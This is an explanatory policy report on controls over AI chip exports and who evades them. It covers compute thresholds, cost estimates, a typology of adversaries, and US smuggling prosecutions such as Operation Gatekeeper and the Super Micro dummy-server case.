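# Who evades controls on AI chips: states, companies, ideological groups, criminals and insiders compared

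## Controls on AI chips and the kinds of adversary they face

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running large AI models. The best-known are the H100 and H200 and the newer B200 and B300, all sold by the American company Nvidia. Most buyers get them inside an AI server, a machine that usually holds eight. A compute-control regime is any set of national or international rules that limits who may hold such chips or what they may use them for. The United States has run the most developed one since October 2022, aimed mainly at China, but chips still get past it. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believes smugglers are moving computers containing his company's chips, according to The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*.

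Smugglers are one of several kinds of adversary that controls on AI chips face. A company that wants to train a model, a government barred from buying chips, a sect that wants to change the world and a sales manager with a quota to meet all have reasons to break the rules. They differ in how much money they have, what access they have to chips and what they stand to lose.

### Why regulators start with the chips

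A government can try to control AI through chips, data, algorithms or finished models. Chips are physical objects, while the other three are information and can be copied at almost no cost. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists three properties that make computing power easier to govern than the rest. It is detectable, because large training runs need buildings full of equipment that draw a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a seller can refuse to supply a chip. It is quantifiable in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip. The total FLOP used to train a model, called its training compute, gives a rough idea of how capable the model will be.

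Export controls can keep advanced chips from a buyer only while few companies make them. In 2023 three companies (TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States) dominated advanced logic chip manufacturing, and Ansari expects the controls to weaken if production becomes less concentrated. That may already be happening in China. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) reports a projection by TrendForce, a market-research firm, that Chinese suppliers led by Huawei and Cambricon will take nearly 80 percent of the country's AI server market in 2026. The foreign share is projected to fall from 34 percent to 21 percent. But market share is a poor guide to quality, and the controls themselves reduce the foreign share. According to The Straits Times, Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said that Chinese developers were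 still training their models on cutting-edge Nvidia chips.

Electricity meters and infrared images can reveal a large cluster of chips, but climate simulations and financial models also draw a lot of power for long periods. Ansari found no published study of how often detection by power use alone would mistakenly flag such work.

### Three kinds of rule

An export control is a law that requires a government licence to send a product to certain countries or buyers. The restrictions depend on the destination and the end user. The end user is the person or organisation that will operate the chips, and may not be the buyer. The typical violation is diversion, which means moving chips from the declared end user or place to one that is not allowed to have them.

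A training-compute threshold applies to models rather than chip shipments. Above a set number of FLOP, a developer must report a training run, must get a licence for it, or may not carry it out. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs, for most models above 10²⁶ FLOP, until a new administration revoked the order in January 2025. Both systems relied on developers' own figures. Ansari points out that no jurisdiction has an independent technical means of checking them, and experts still dispute how to count the FLOP in a model that builds on an earlier one.

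A worldwide limit on chips or training is so far only a proposal. The fullest draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit whose researchers think superintelligent AI could lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. These limits are low. The paper estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the proposed cap. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each would want its own means of verifying what the other did.

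The authors concede that the political will for such an agreement is lacking. So only export controls and training-compute thresholds exist today. The closest Washington and Beijing have come to a treaty is the dialogue on AI risks announced after their September 2026 summit, but that dialogue does not limit chips.

### US policy towards China in late 2026

For three years the American rules mostly got tighter. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* lists the changes. In October 2022 Washington cut China off from advanced chips. A year later it extended the restrictions to chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the performance limits, and to companies abroad with headquarters in China. In January 2025 the Biden administration imposed a worldwide licence requirement, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. That May, days before the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration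 announced that it would not enforce it.

The United States then partly reopened chip sales to China. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a strong chip but no longer the company's best. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that handles export licences, set out the details in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Since 15 January 2026 it has reviewed applications for the H200, AMD's comparable MI325X and weaker chips case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them.

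To meet the conditions, an exporter must certify that American customers will not have to wait longer for their own orders, and it may ship to China and Macau no more than half the quantity of a product that it ships to users in the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each shipment, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the country on their way to China, which subjects them to a 25 percent duty. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* traces the duty to a proclamation that Trump signed the same day. The Chinese recipient must also verify who its own customers are, through know-your-customer checks, so that barred parties cannot use the chips remotely.

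The reopening is also limited to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS would still presume refusal of a licence if the same H200 were shipped to China from a third country, or to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia. The licence requirement for such subsidiaries was evidently not clear to everyone, since BIS restated it in guidance on Sunday, 31 May 2026. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, call the weekend release rare.

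The number of chips that have arrived under the new policy is hard to establish. Companies asked to send 3.4 million and BIS approved 879,868, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to congressional records described in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Reuters also puts the approved total at nearly 900,000, for December 2025 to May 2026. Approved chips have not necessarily been delivered, and in July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", as quoted in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

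Sales picked up in the autumn and then stopped. Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it said that it was no longer shipping them and gave no reason. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) adds that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, because Beijing restricts imports to favour domestic chips. If the $2.4 billion had paid for all 600,000, each would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of what such a chip sells for, so either most of the Hong Kong stock is missing from that sales figure or the count is wrong.

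While allowing some chips into China, the US government moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to chips elsewhere. These companies had been renting time on Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is a combined 12 million units of "total processing performance", the official speed rating, across all the chips involved. That equals 758 H100s, as calculated in The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence or stop, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

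The same rule requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a higher risk of diversion, though buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt if they report monthly. It also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Whether the rentals were lawful before November is disputed. Reuters says the earlier rules left a gap, while BIS now maintains that a 2023 control already covered data centres that mainly served a Chinese company.

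The policy could shift again. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump has suggested Nvidia might sell Blackwell chips (the B200 and B300) to China in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced.

The reopening makes violations harder for enforcers to identify. Before 2026, an H200 in a Chinese data centre was close to proof of a violation. Now it may have been sold under a licence, so an investigator has to find out who bought it, when and by what route. The buyer's identity, rather than the chip, is the evidence in a case mentioned in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). Reuters found that a Chinese university with deep ties to the army bought H200s in October 2026 although it was on a US export blacklist.

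### What a threshold costs in chips, money and power

Which adversaries could reach a given threshold depends first on how many chips it takes. The official rating of an H100 is 15,832. Dividing by 16, the number of bits in the arithmetic commonly used for training, gives about 989 trillion operations a second, or close to 10¹⁵ FLOP. No training run keeps its chips fully busy, since they wait for data and for each other. A common assumption is that 40 percent of the theoretical speed turns into useful work. Ninety days contain 7,776,000 seconds, so one chip delivers

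989 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Dividing each threshold by that yield gives the number of chips.

| Training compute | Where the number appears | H100s needed for 90 days | Cost at $35,000 a chip | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban in the proposed treaty | about 325 | $11 million | 0.5 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | about 3,250 | $114 million | 4.6 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Revoked US order | about 32,500 | $1.1 billion | 46 MW |

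The price comes from a criminal case in which federal prosecutors allege that Greg Lui, who owns a computer business in California, bought 27 servers with H100s for about $7.6 million, according to NDTV Profit. NDTV Profit did not say how many chips each server held. If it was the usual eight, the price was about $35,200 per chip, including the rest of the server. Scher and colleagues put 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or $31,250 each, so the estimate is at least roughly right.

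The power column uses a rougher assumption of 1.4 kilowatts per chip. This is double the 700-watt maximum that Nvidia specifies for the server version of the H100, to allow for the rest of the server, the network and the cooling. A very efficient data centre would need less.

These figures cover only one successful run. A developer also pays for experiments, failed attempts and staff, which can easily cost more than the final run. But a newer chip, the B200, is officially rated at about 2.3 times the speed of an H100, so about 1,430 of them would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in the same 90 days. Renting lowers the cost further, because the developer pays for three months of use rather than the machine's whole life.

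The easiest way to make up for a shortage of chips is to run them for longer. An adversary who can wait a year needs only about 800 H100s to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. This explains why the treaty leaves so few chips, 16 H100s, unmonitored. That many would need about five years to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP that the treaty forbids, though they would pass its monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in less than three weeks.

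The American limit on remote access is far looser. On the same assumptions, 758 H100s reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 39 days and 10²⁵ in a little over a year. Screening data centres by power is also coarse. In May 2025 BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, but a centre just below that size could hold some 7,000 H100s, enough to exceed the EU's threshold in about six weeks. BIS wrote the rules to slow a rival country's AI industry, not to stop a single training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, so these gaps are not flaws in the rules as such.

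### Five adversaries, four questions

The people and organizations that might break controls on AI chips differ in what they want, how much they can spend, what access they start with, and what they would lose if caught. Based on these differences, they fall into five broad types: states, companies, ideological groups, criminals and insiders.

| Adversary | What it wants | What it can spend | Access at the start | What being caught costs |
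|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Military and economic strength; independence from a rival's suppliers | Billions of dollars | Its own territory, laws and spies; sometimes its own chip factories | Sanctions, or the collapse of an agreement it values |
| Company | Chips to train and run models that earn money | From millions to billions | An ordinary customer's dealings with sellers and cloud providers | Fines, a place on a trade blacklist, loss of supply |
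| Ideological group | An outcome that its beliefs demand | Members' savings and donations, occasionally large | Whatever the public can buy | Prison and dissolution, which members may accept |
| Criminal | The difference between the lawful price and what a barred buyer will pay | Mostly the buyer's money | A trading business, freight contacts, paperwork | Prison and forfeited profits |
| Insider | Pay, promotion, loyalty or revenge | Little of their own | A job at a chip maker, server builder, cloud provider or inspectorate | Job, career and possibly liberty |

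A state that is only the target of another country's export controls breaks no promise by acquiring the chips, and most of the legal risk falls on the suppliers and agents who help it. A state that has signed a treaty does break a promise if it evades the controls, and its rivals may abandon their own restraint if they find out. China is in the first position today and would be in the second under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose.

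Unlike the other adversaries, companies usually want to keep doing business with the suppliers the rules govern. An enforcer can therefore put pressure on them without a trial, since blacklisting a company can end its access to chips overnight. The threat of blacklisting is weak against an ideological group, because it may need the chips only once.

The types describe roles, and one scheme can involve several of them. A smuggler needs a buyer, often a company. That company may be working for a state, and someone at the manufacturer may be deliberately ignoring the scheme. Classifying the scheme by its most visible member can mislead, because if the smuggler is arrested, the buyer still wants the chips, still has the money and can easily find another smuggler.

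### Earlier rankings and what they miss

Researchers have previously sorted adversaries mostly by technical skill. In April 2026, Ansari distinguished three tiers of adversary for controls built into chips. Commercial actors want to avoid licence costs or reporting duties. They attack the logic of a control, for instance by altering the chip's built-in software. Ansari thinks existing protections can in principle counter these attacks if manufacturers apply the protections properly. Well-resourced non-state actors can also attack the hardware, but only selectively, for example by measuring a chip's electrical behaviour to extract its secret keys. Nation-states have laboratories that can open a chip and rewire it.

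Rewiring thousands of chips one at a time makes no economic sense, even for a nation-state. Ansari worries more about a state planting a weakness at the design stage or in the factory, where it would spread through an entire production run. He concludes that protection need not be perfect. Breaking the control has to cost commercial and non-state actors more than complying with it. To guard against states, the chip should be tamper-evident, meaning that interference leaves traces an inspector can find, even if nothing prevents it. His model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for signs that a country has interfered with nuclear safeguards.

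*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, sorts attackers who might steal a model's weights into five classes. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and a thief can copy them as a file. The classes run from an amateur with a few days and about $1,000 to a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, with a budget of up to $1 billion. Cybercrime syndicates and insiders are both in the third class. The scale fits chip controls less well than hacking, where skill and money tend to go together, because somebody who wants 3,250 chips needs $114 million and a building but need not know anything about computer security.

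In *Secure, Governable Chips* (Center for a New American Security, also 2024), Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers instead grade the setting in which a chip operates by how hostile its owner is. The grades range from an owner with little reason to interfere, through one who would cheat but does not want to be noticed, to one who will attack the chip openly. This is more useful to an enforcer, because a tamper-evident seal deters only owners who want to avoid detection.

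A ranking by skill leaves out access and motive, among other things. An employee who approves orders may have little technical ability and still do more damage than a skilled laboratory, yet Ansari's three tiers have no obvious place for that employee. An ideological group and a smuggling ring could both count as well-resourced non-state actors, but the ring will give up when smuggling stops being profitable, and the group may not.

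The test that breaking a control should cost more than complying with it also has a weakness, because it assumes that compliance is available at some price. That is true for a company that could apply for a licence but would rather not. But a Chinese developer that wants the B300 in late 2026 has no realistic route to a licence, so it will compare the cost of evasion with the value of having the chips, which can be very high. A control that is adequate against a company trying to save on paperwork may therefore fail against an equally skilled company with no lawful way to buy.

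Ansari's tiers describe attacks on a chip by somebody who already has it, and most of the protections in his scheme do not yet exist in a form that could support a treaty. The tiers' largest omission is the adversary who evades controls without attacking a chip. The charges against Lui, which no court has yet tested, allege false paperwork and shipments through Malaysia and Singapore, but no attack on a chip. Prosecutors say servers worth more than $300 million reached China this way.

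## Smugglers who work for profit: Operation Gatekeeper

The charges against Lui are part of a series of American cases against brokers who buy AI chips on the open market and pass them to buyers who are barred from having them. The best documented is Operation Gatekeeper, which ended a smuggling network. Federal prosecutors in Houston announced it on 8 December 2025, the same day Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip the network had smuggled.

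Prosecutors charged three men. Alan Hao Hsu bought the chips through his Texas company, Hao Global. Fanyue Gong allegedly hired workers to disguise them, and Benlin Yuan allegedly tried to recover them after federal agents seized them. Hsu and his company pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports on 10 October 2025, according to *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas). Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty, so what follows about them is allegation.

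### What Hsu told the seller

Hsu agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100s and H200s for about $160 million, according to The Wire China, which read his plea agreement. The seller was Lenovo, a computer maker with headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina. Nothing in the court documents suggests that Lenovo knew where the chips were going.

The first purchase, in October 2024, was of 60 baseboards for $10.8 million. A baseboard is the circuit board that connects up to eight chips inside an AI server. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that the end user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A courier collected the boards in North Carolina and flew them from New York to Singapore and on to Hong Kong. Sending goods through a third country, called transshipment, is often lawful, but here it hid the destination.

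Lenovo told The Wire China that it had made an ordinary domestic sale to a customer who lied about his identity and paperwork. A licence is needed only when chips leave the country, so Lenovo had nothing to apply for and BIS had no application to examine. But Hao Global was a strange customer for an order of that size. It had "virtually no assets or resources", according to Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston (quoted in Dennis, 2026, *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*). Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, told The Wire China that the question for Lenovo was whether it should have checked more carefully. Lenovo says its compliance programme is rigorous.

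The second order, priced at $55.6 million, was for 300 baseboards carrying 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s. This time Hsu named an AI company in Thailand as the end user. The buyer was Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics firm that The Wire China traced to Shengda, a company in Shenzhen that handles freight for data centres.

The $160 million covers chips that Hsu and others exported or tried to export, so it overstates what reached China. In *Criminal Complaint*, Fox (2025), the BIS agent who swore out the complaint against Yuan, put Hao Global's actual purchases at $60 million or more. That fits the two orders, which total $66.4 million.

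### How the network came apart

According to CyberScoop, BIS agents seized the first instalment of the second order in Atlanta in February 2025 because the shipping information was wrong.

Hsu then began sending chips to warehouses around New York, where Gong's workers allegedly took over. Gong, a former IBM engineer, had a company in Brooklyn that looked after computers for internet cafes, supermarkets and karaoke businesses. O'Neill (2025), the agent who swore the case against him, alleges in *Criminal Complaint* that Gong directed the workers through a group chat of 20 to 30 people and paid them in cash or by cheque. They covered Nvidia's labels with labels reading "SANDKYAN", a brand that investigators believe does not exist. Export papers then described such shipments as "adapters" and listed their destination as a freight depot near Toronto's airport. One worker, who said Gong had never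 explained the purpose of the work, told agents he had seen videos about the export ban and suspected "it was not a good thing".

On 10 May 2025 agents received a tip about pallets of Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse. The Wire China could not establish who gave it. Two days later an undercover agent who spoke Mandarin went in, found two men covering labels and asked why. One said it was for "export purposes" and that they should probably not discuss it. Agents removed the chips the next day.

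The government had the chips, but the buyers thought the undercover agent had stolen them. A week later one of the buyers offered him $1 million for their return, on condition that somebody inspected them first. Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of Beijing Asiacom, a data-centre company whose clients include Alibaba and ByteDance, allegedly organised the inspection. On 27 May six inspectors, at least four of them his employees, opened every box while agents watched. The network then wired the $1 million to an account that the government had set up. The next morning three trucks came to collect the chips, and BIS arrived too. A member of the network's group chat told the others to dissolve it and "delete everyone".

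The detained goods, worth about $30.3 million, included 91 baseboards with 728 H200s. Yuan and his superiors in Beijing allegedly spent the following days working out a false account of who had bought them. Fox describes a planning document whose author conceded that the Colorado company posing as the owner could not withstand close scrutiny. The author suggested building the company a simple website if they used it anyway. Yuan worried that investigators would easily spot the altered paperwork.

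One of Yuan's employees was already informing for the agents. He told them about 85 older A100 chips in the company's Virginia office, and they followed the shipment to another New Jersey warehouse. Papers there listed Germany as the destination. Within days, new papers listed Taiwan instead, and BIS stopped the shipment before it flew.

Hsu faced up to ten years in prison and was due to be sentenced on 18 February 2026. He had agreed to cooperate, which could shorten his term, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. Yuan faces up to 20 years and Gong up to ten, and both were awaiting a jury trial in March 2026. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports guilty pleas, judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence across five American cases, including the Houston case, but does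 not link most of these outcomes to specific cases.

Sentences can fall far below the maximum. In June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

### A property firm in Tampa and a computer business near Los Angeles

Janford Realtor was a smaller operation. In November 2025, prosecutors charged four people with using this supposed property company in Tampa, Florida, as a front company, meaning one whose stated business hides who it buys for. According to EconoTimes, prosecutors say Janford had never completed a property deal. It received $3.89 million in wire transfers from China and allegedly sent 400 A100s there through Malaysia and Thailand. Accounts differ on whether 50 H200s also reached China. Maruccia writes in *Federal authorities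 take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* that they did, while Dennis, citing the Justice Department, writes that agents stopped them.

One of the four, Brian Raymond of Huntsville, Alabama, allegedly supplied chips to Janford and received $2 million from it. Janford's orders would have looked like a small reseller's, since a few hundred older chips is a modest purchase. Its name was odd, but a supplier involved in the scheme would have had no reason to question it.

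The allegations against Lui involve far more money and a simpler deception. He owned Earthmade Computer, a real business east of Los Angeles, and bought servers for supposed customers in Malaysia and Singapore. Sales to those countries needed no licence at the time. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), prosecutors cite a packing list showing that an order of 27 servers was shipped from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, an alleged accomplice told a Malaysian official by email that all 27 had gone to China. Earthmade received more than $176 million in 2024 from two Malaysian shipping companies.

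A customs officer in Los Angeles might have opened those crates and found nothing wrong, because the servers really were going to Malaysia. The violation became visible only when they left for China. Catching it would have taken an end-use check, which is an inspection after the sale to see whether the chips are where the buyer said they would be. The licence requirement that has covered Malaysia and Singapore since November 2026 lets BIS ask questions earlier, but applicants can also lie on the licence form.

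In the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), an FBI official says that Lui sold to the Chinese government. Even if he did, his motive could have been profit.

### What brokers want and what they risk

Brokers profit from the difference between chip prices in the United States and China. In July 2025 the Financial Times found servers with eight B200s selling in China for about 50 percent more than in the United States. Hsu dealt in older chips and his margin is not known, but a 50 percent markup on his second order would have brought in an extra $28 million, to be split among everyone in the chain. Grunewald told The Wire China that many smugglers are opportunists, some with a legitimate trading company, who notice how profitable it is to resell AI chips.

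The customer supplies the money to buy the chips. Fortune Global wired $1.5 million to Hao Global on 15 January 2025, and two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same sum as a deposit. In all, more than $50 million from China reached Hsu and his company. A broker's own wealth is therefore a poor guide to how much he can buy. The court could fine Hao Global up to twice its gain from the crime, but fines have little force against a broker's firm because an empty company cannot pay them.

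Brokers can also replace their companies cheaply. When agents visited the Colorado address of a company named on export papers, they found a shared office where nobody had heard of the company. Fortune Global's website disappeared after The Wire China asked Shengda for comment. Trade blacklists are therefore weak against brokers, even if they work well against companies with a reputation to protect.

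Brokers and their helpers have little reason to stay loyal once agents arrive. Hsu agreed to cooperate, a hired worker described Gong's instructions, and Yuan's employee took photographs for the investigators. On the Chinese companies' side, by contrast, one of Yuan's superiors called Fortune Global a "best friend" of the firm and promised an all-out effort to recover its chips. Fox describes no payment to Yuan for his help. Yuan looks more like a manager doing what head office asked than a broker, and such a person may be harder to persuade to cooperate because he is protecting a career and a business relationship.

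If profit is the motive, narrowing the price gap should reduce smuggling. The Wire China expected legal sales of the H200 to have that effect, but only for the chips that became legal. Buyers in China still have no legal way to get Blackwell chips, and brokers can easily switch to selling those.

### How many chips reach China

In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), published by the Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so they had to infer the numbers from news reports and other indirect evidence.

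In July 2025 the Financial Times concluded from sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people in the trade that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's chips had reached China in the three months after Washington tightened controls that spring. B200 servers were selling there for up to about $489,000, and at that price $1 billion buys roughly 16,000 chips. At that pace, about 65,000 would arrive in a year. This is within Grunewald and Fist's range but less than half their middle estimate, though the newspaper's figure was a minimum.

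Court cases give a smaller number. Dennis adds up four American prosecutions, the largest involving Super Micro servers, and gets about $974 million. Hsu paid around $23,000 a chip for baseboards, and Lui allegedly paid around $35,000 a chip for complete servers. At those prices, $974 million would buy between 28,000 and 42,000 chips. That total covers several years and includes goods that agents seized, so it is not a count of the chips that reached China.

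Either prosecutors have found only a small part of the trade or the middle estimate of 140,000 is too high. The first is more likely, because smugglers who avoid arrest leave no court record and agents needed a tip to find the New Jersey warehouse.

### Whether smuggled data centres work

Nvidia says smuggled chips are of little use. A spokesperson told The Wire China that building data centres from them is "a nonstarter, both technically and economically", because the systems are complex and Nvidia provides no support or repairs for restricted products. After Lui's arrest, the company called smuggling "a losing proposition", NDTV Profit reported. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, because lawmakers have less reason to tighten the rules on its sales if smuggling does not work.

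The argument holds best for the largest projects. Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that schemes like Hsu's are unlikely to supply the clusters of 100,000 chips or more that leading developers need, but that research institutes and military users often run simulations on much smaller clusters. Hsu's whole order, gathered in one place, could have passed the EU's training threshold in about six weeks. Nvidia replies that the Chinese military has plenty of domestic chips and no reason to depend on American ones. That is hard to reconcile with the army-linked university's purchase of H200s in October 2026.

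Buyers can also get their chips repaired without Nvidia. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen specialised in repairing Nvidia's AI chips, one of them handling up to 500 a month. The companies around Fortune Global also had relevant experience, since Shengda handles data-centre freight and Asiacom provides data-centre services.

The evidence that a leading developer has trained a model on smuggled chips is weaker. In February 2026 Reuters quoted an unnamed senior Trump administration official as saying that DeepSeek may have trained its latest model on Blackwell chips. This is a single source, from a government with a stake in the matter. The black-market price is more persuasive evidence that smuggled chips are being used, because customers would not keep paying 50 percent extra for machines they could not run.

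### Thieves who want the computing power themselves

Some criminals steal computing power rather than chips. They break into a company's cloud account, or open one under a false identity, and leave someone else to pay the bill. Charles Parks, a Nebraska man who pleaded guilty to wire fraud in December 2024, used invented companies to obtain $3.5 million worth of computing power from two cloud providers. He used the computing power to mine almost $1 million in cryptocurrency, and a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison.

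Other thieves use stolen passwords to run AI models that a cloud provider hosts and sell the access. Sysdig, a cloud-security company, named this "LLMjacking" in 2024 and calculated that it could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. These thieves can query a finished model but don't control the chips, so they cannot use them to train a model of their own.

A stolen account that does give direct access to chips provides little computing power. If a thief runs one server with eight H100s for 30 days before anybody notices, he gets about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP on the same assumptions as before. That is less than a hundredth of the threshold for the proposed treaty's ban. He would need about 1,200 such servers to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in the same 30 days.

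If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, a fraud as large as Parks's, at $3.5 million, would pay for about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is enough to break the treaty's ban but only a sixth of the EU's threshold. The thief would also need the chips together on one fast network, and a cloud provider is far more likely to check a customer who reserves hundreds of connected servers than one who rents a few. Mining cryptocurrency does not require such a network, so it is a much easier use for stolen computing power.

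## Insiders at the suppliers: the Super Micro and Taiwan cases

Hsu was an outsider who had to deceive Lenovo's compliance staff, and a more suspicious seller could have turned him away. In two cases from 2026, prosecutors accuse people who worked for the seller. The American case concerns Super Micro, a California company that builds AI servers around Nvidia's chips. The Taiwanese case also involves Super Micro's servers, and its defendants include an Nvidia manager.

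### Super Micro's customer in Southeast Asia

On 19 March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York unsealed charges against three people connected with Super Micro. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company in 1993, sat on its board and was its senior vice president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a sales manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Sun has since pleaded guilty. Liaw denies the charges and Chang is a fugitive, so the charges against both remain unproven.

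Prosecutors allege in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) that Liaw and Chang, working with brokers who had customers in China, told executives of a Southeast Asian company to order servers as if for its own use. They say Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its own site in Taiwan and delivered them to the company, which prosecutors call Company-1, and that a logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*, Company-1 was in Thailand and the servers went to Alibaba, which denies receiving them. Prosecutors named neither company when they announced the charges.

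Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. They give no figure for diversion in any other period, though news reports often give the full $2.5 billion as the value of the goods smuggled to China. Those weeks in April and May were the last before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect, so anyone who relied on selling to Southeast Asia without a licence had a reason to hurry, although prosecutors do not make this connection in their announcement.

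The number of servers is less clear. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, an FBI official mentions "hundreds of servers". That seems too low, because even at $489,000 each, the price a B200 server could fetch in China, $510 million would buy more than 1,000.

Estimates of the whole trade depend heavily on whether they count $510 million or $2.5 billion. Dennis's total of $974 million for four American prosecutions evidently uses the smaller figure. With the larger one, the total would be nearly $3 billion, enough for about 85,000 chips at $35,000 each. That would be much closer to Grunewald and Fist's middle estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips, though their estimate is for 2024 alone and the court cases cover several years.

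### Dummy servers in a warehouse

Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious and, as Company-1's orders grew, put holds on shipments and began audits, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which summarises the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly tried to get the holds removed. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* recounts that during another inspection, the company's auditor was allegedly off-site entertaining himself.

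Super Micro audited Company-1's stock in August 2025. Prosecutors say that the servers had already gone to China by then, and that the defendants had filled the storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas.

Some of the same dummies were used again that December, when the Commerce Department sent an officer for an end-use check. Before the visit, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked the dummies, used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers, and repacked the dummies in Super Micro's boxes. Surveillance cameras filmed the two men, and prosecutors published stills with both men circled. The prosecutors did not say whose cameras these were.

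The preparations suggest that the defendants expected inspectors to count boxes and read labels. A dummy server cannot run a program, so an inspector who picked a few machines at random and asked to see them working would have exposed the dummies. But servers in a warehouse are not plugged in, and an inspector who accepts that they are in storage has no obvious reason to ask for a demonstration.

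The storage was itself suspicious, because AI servers lose value quickly as better chips come out. If they lose all their value evenly over five years, $2.5 billion worth of them loses about $1.4 million a day, whether or not anybody uses them. A customer may have an innocent reason to leave servers in boxes, since new data centres can wait months for an electricity connection. But a customer who keeps buying while thousands of earlier machines sit idle should be able to say which building they are for and when it will have power. The false leases were allegedly meant to answer such questions.

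### Sun's guilty plea and Liaw's trial

On 8 October 2026 Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan to four counts. The Indian Express lists them as conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. The original charges did not include obstruction. According to the indictment, Sun helped to stage the dummies and made false statements to the Commerce officer who came to see them.

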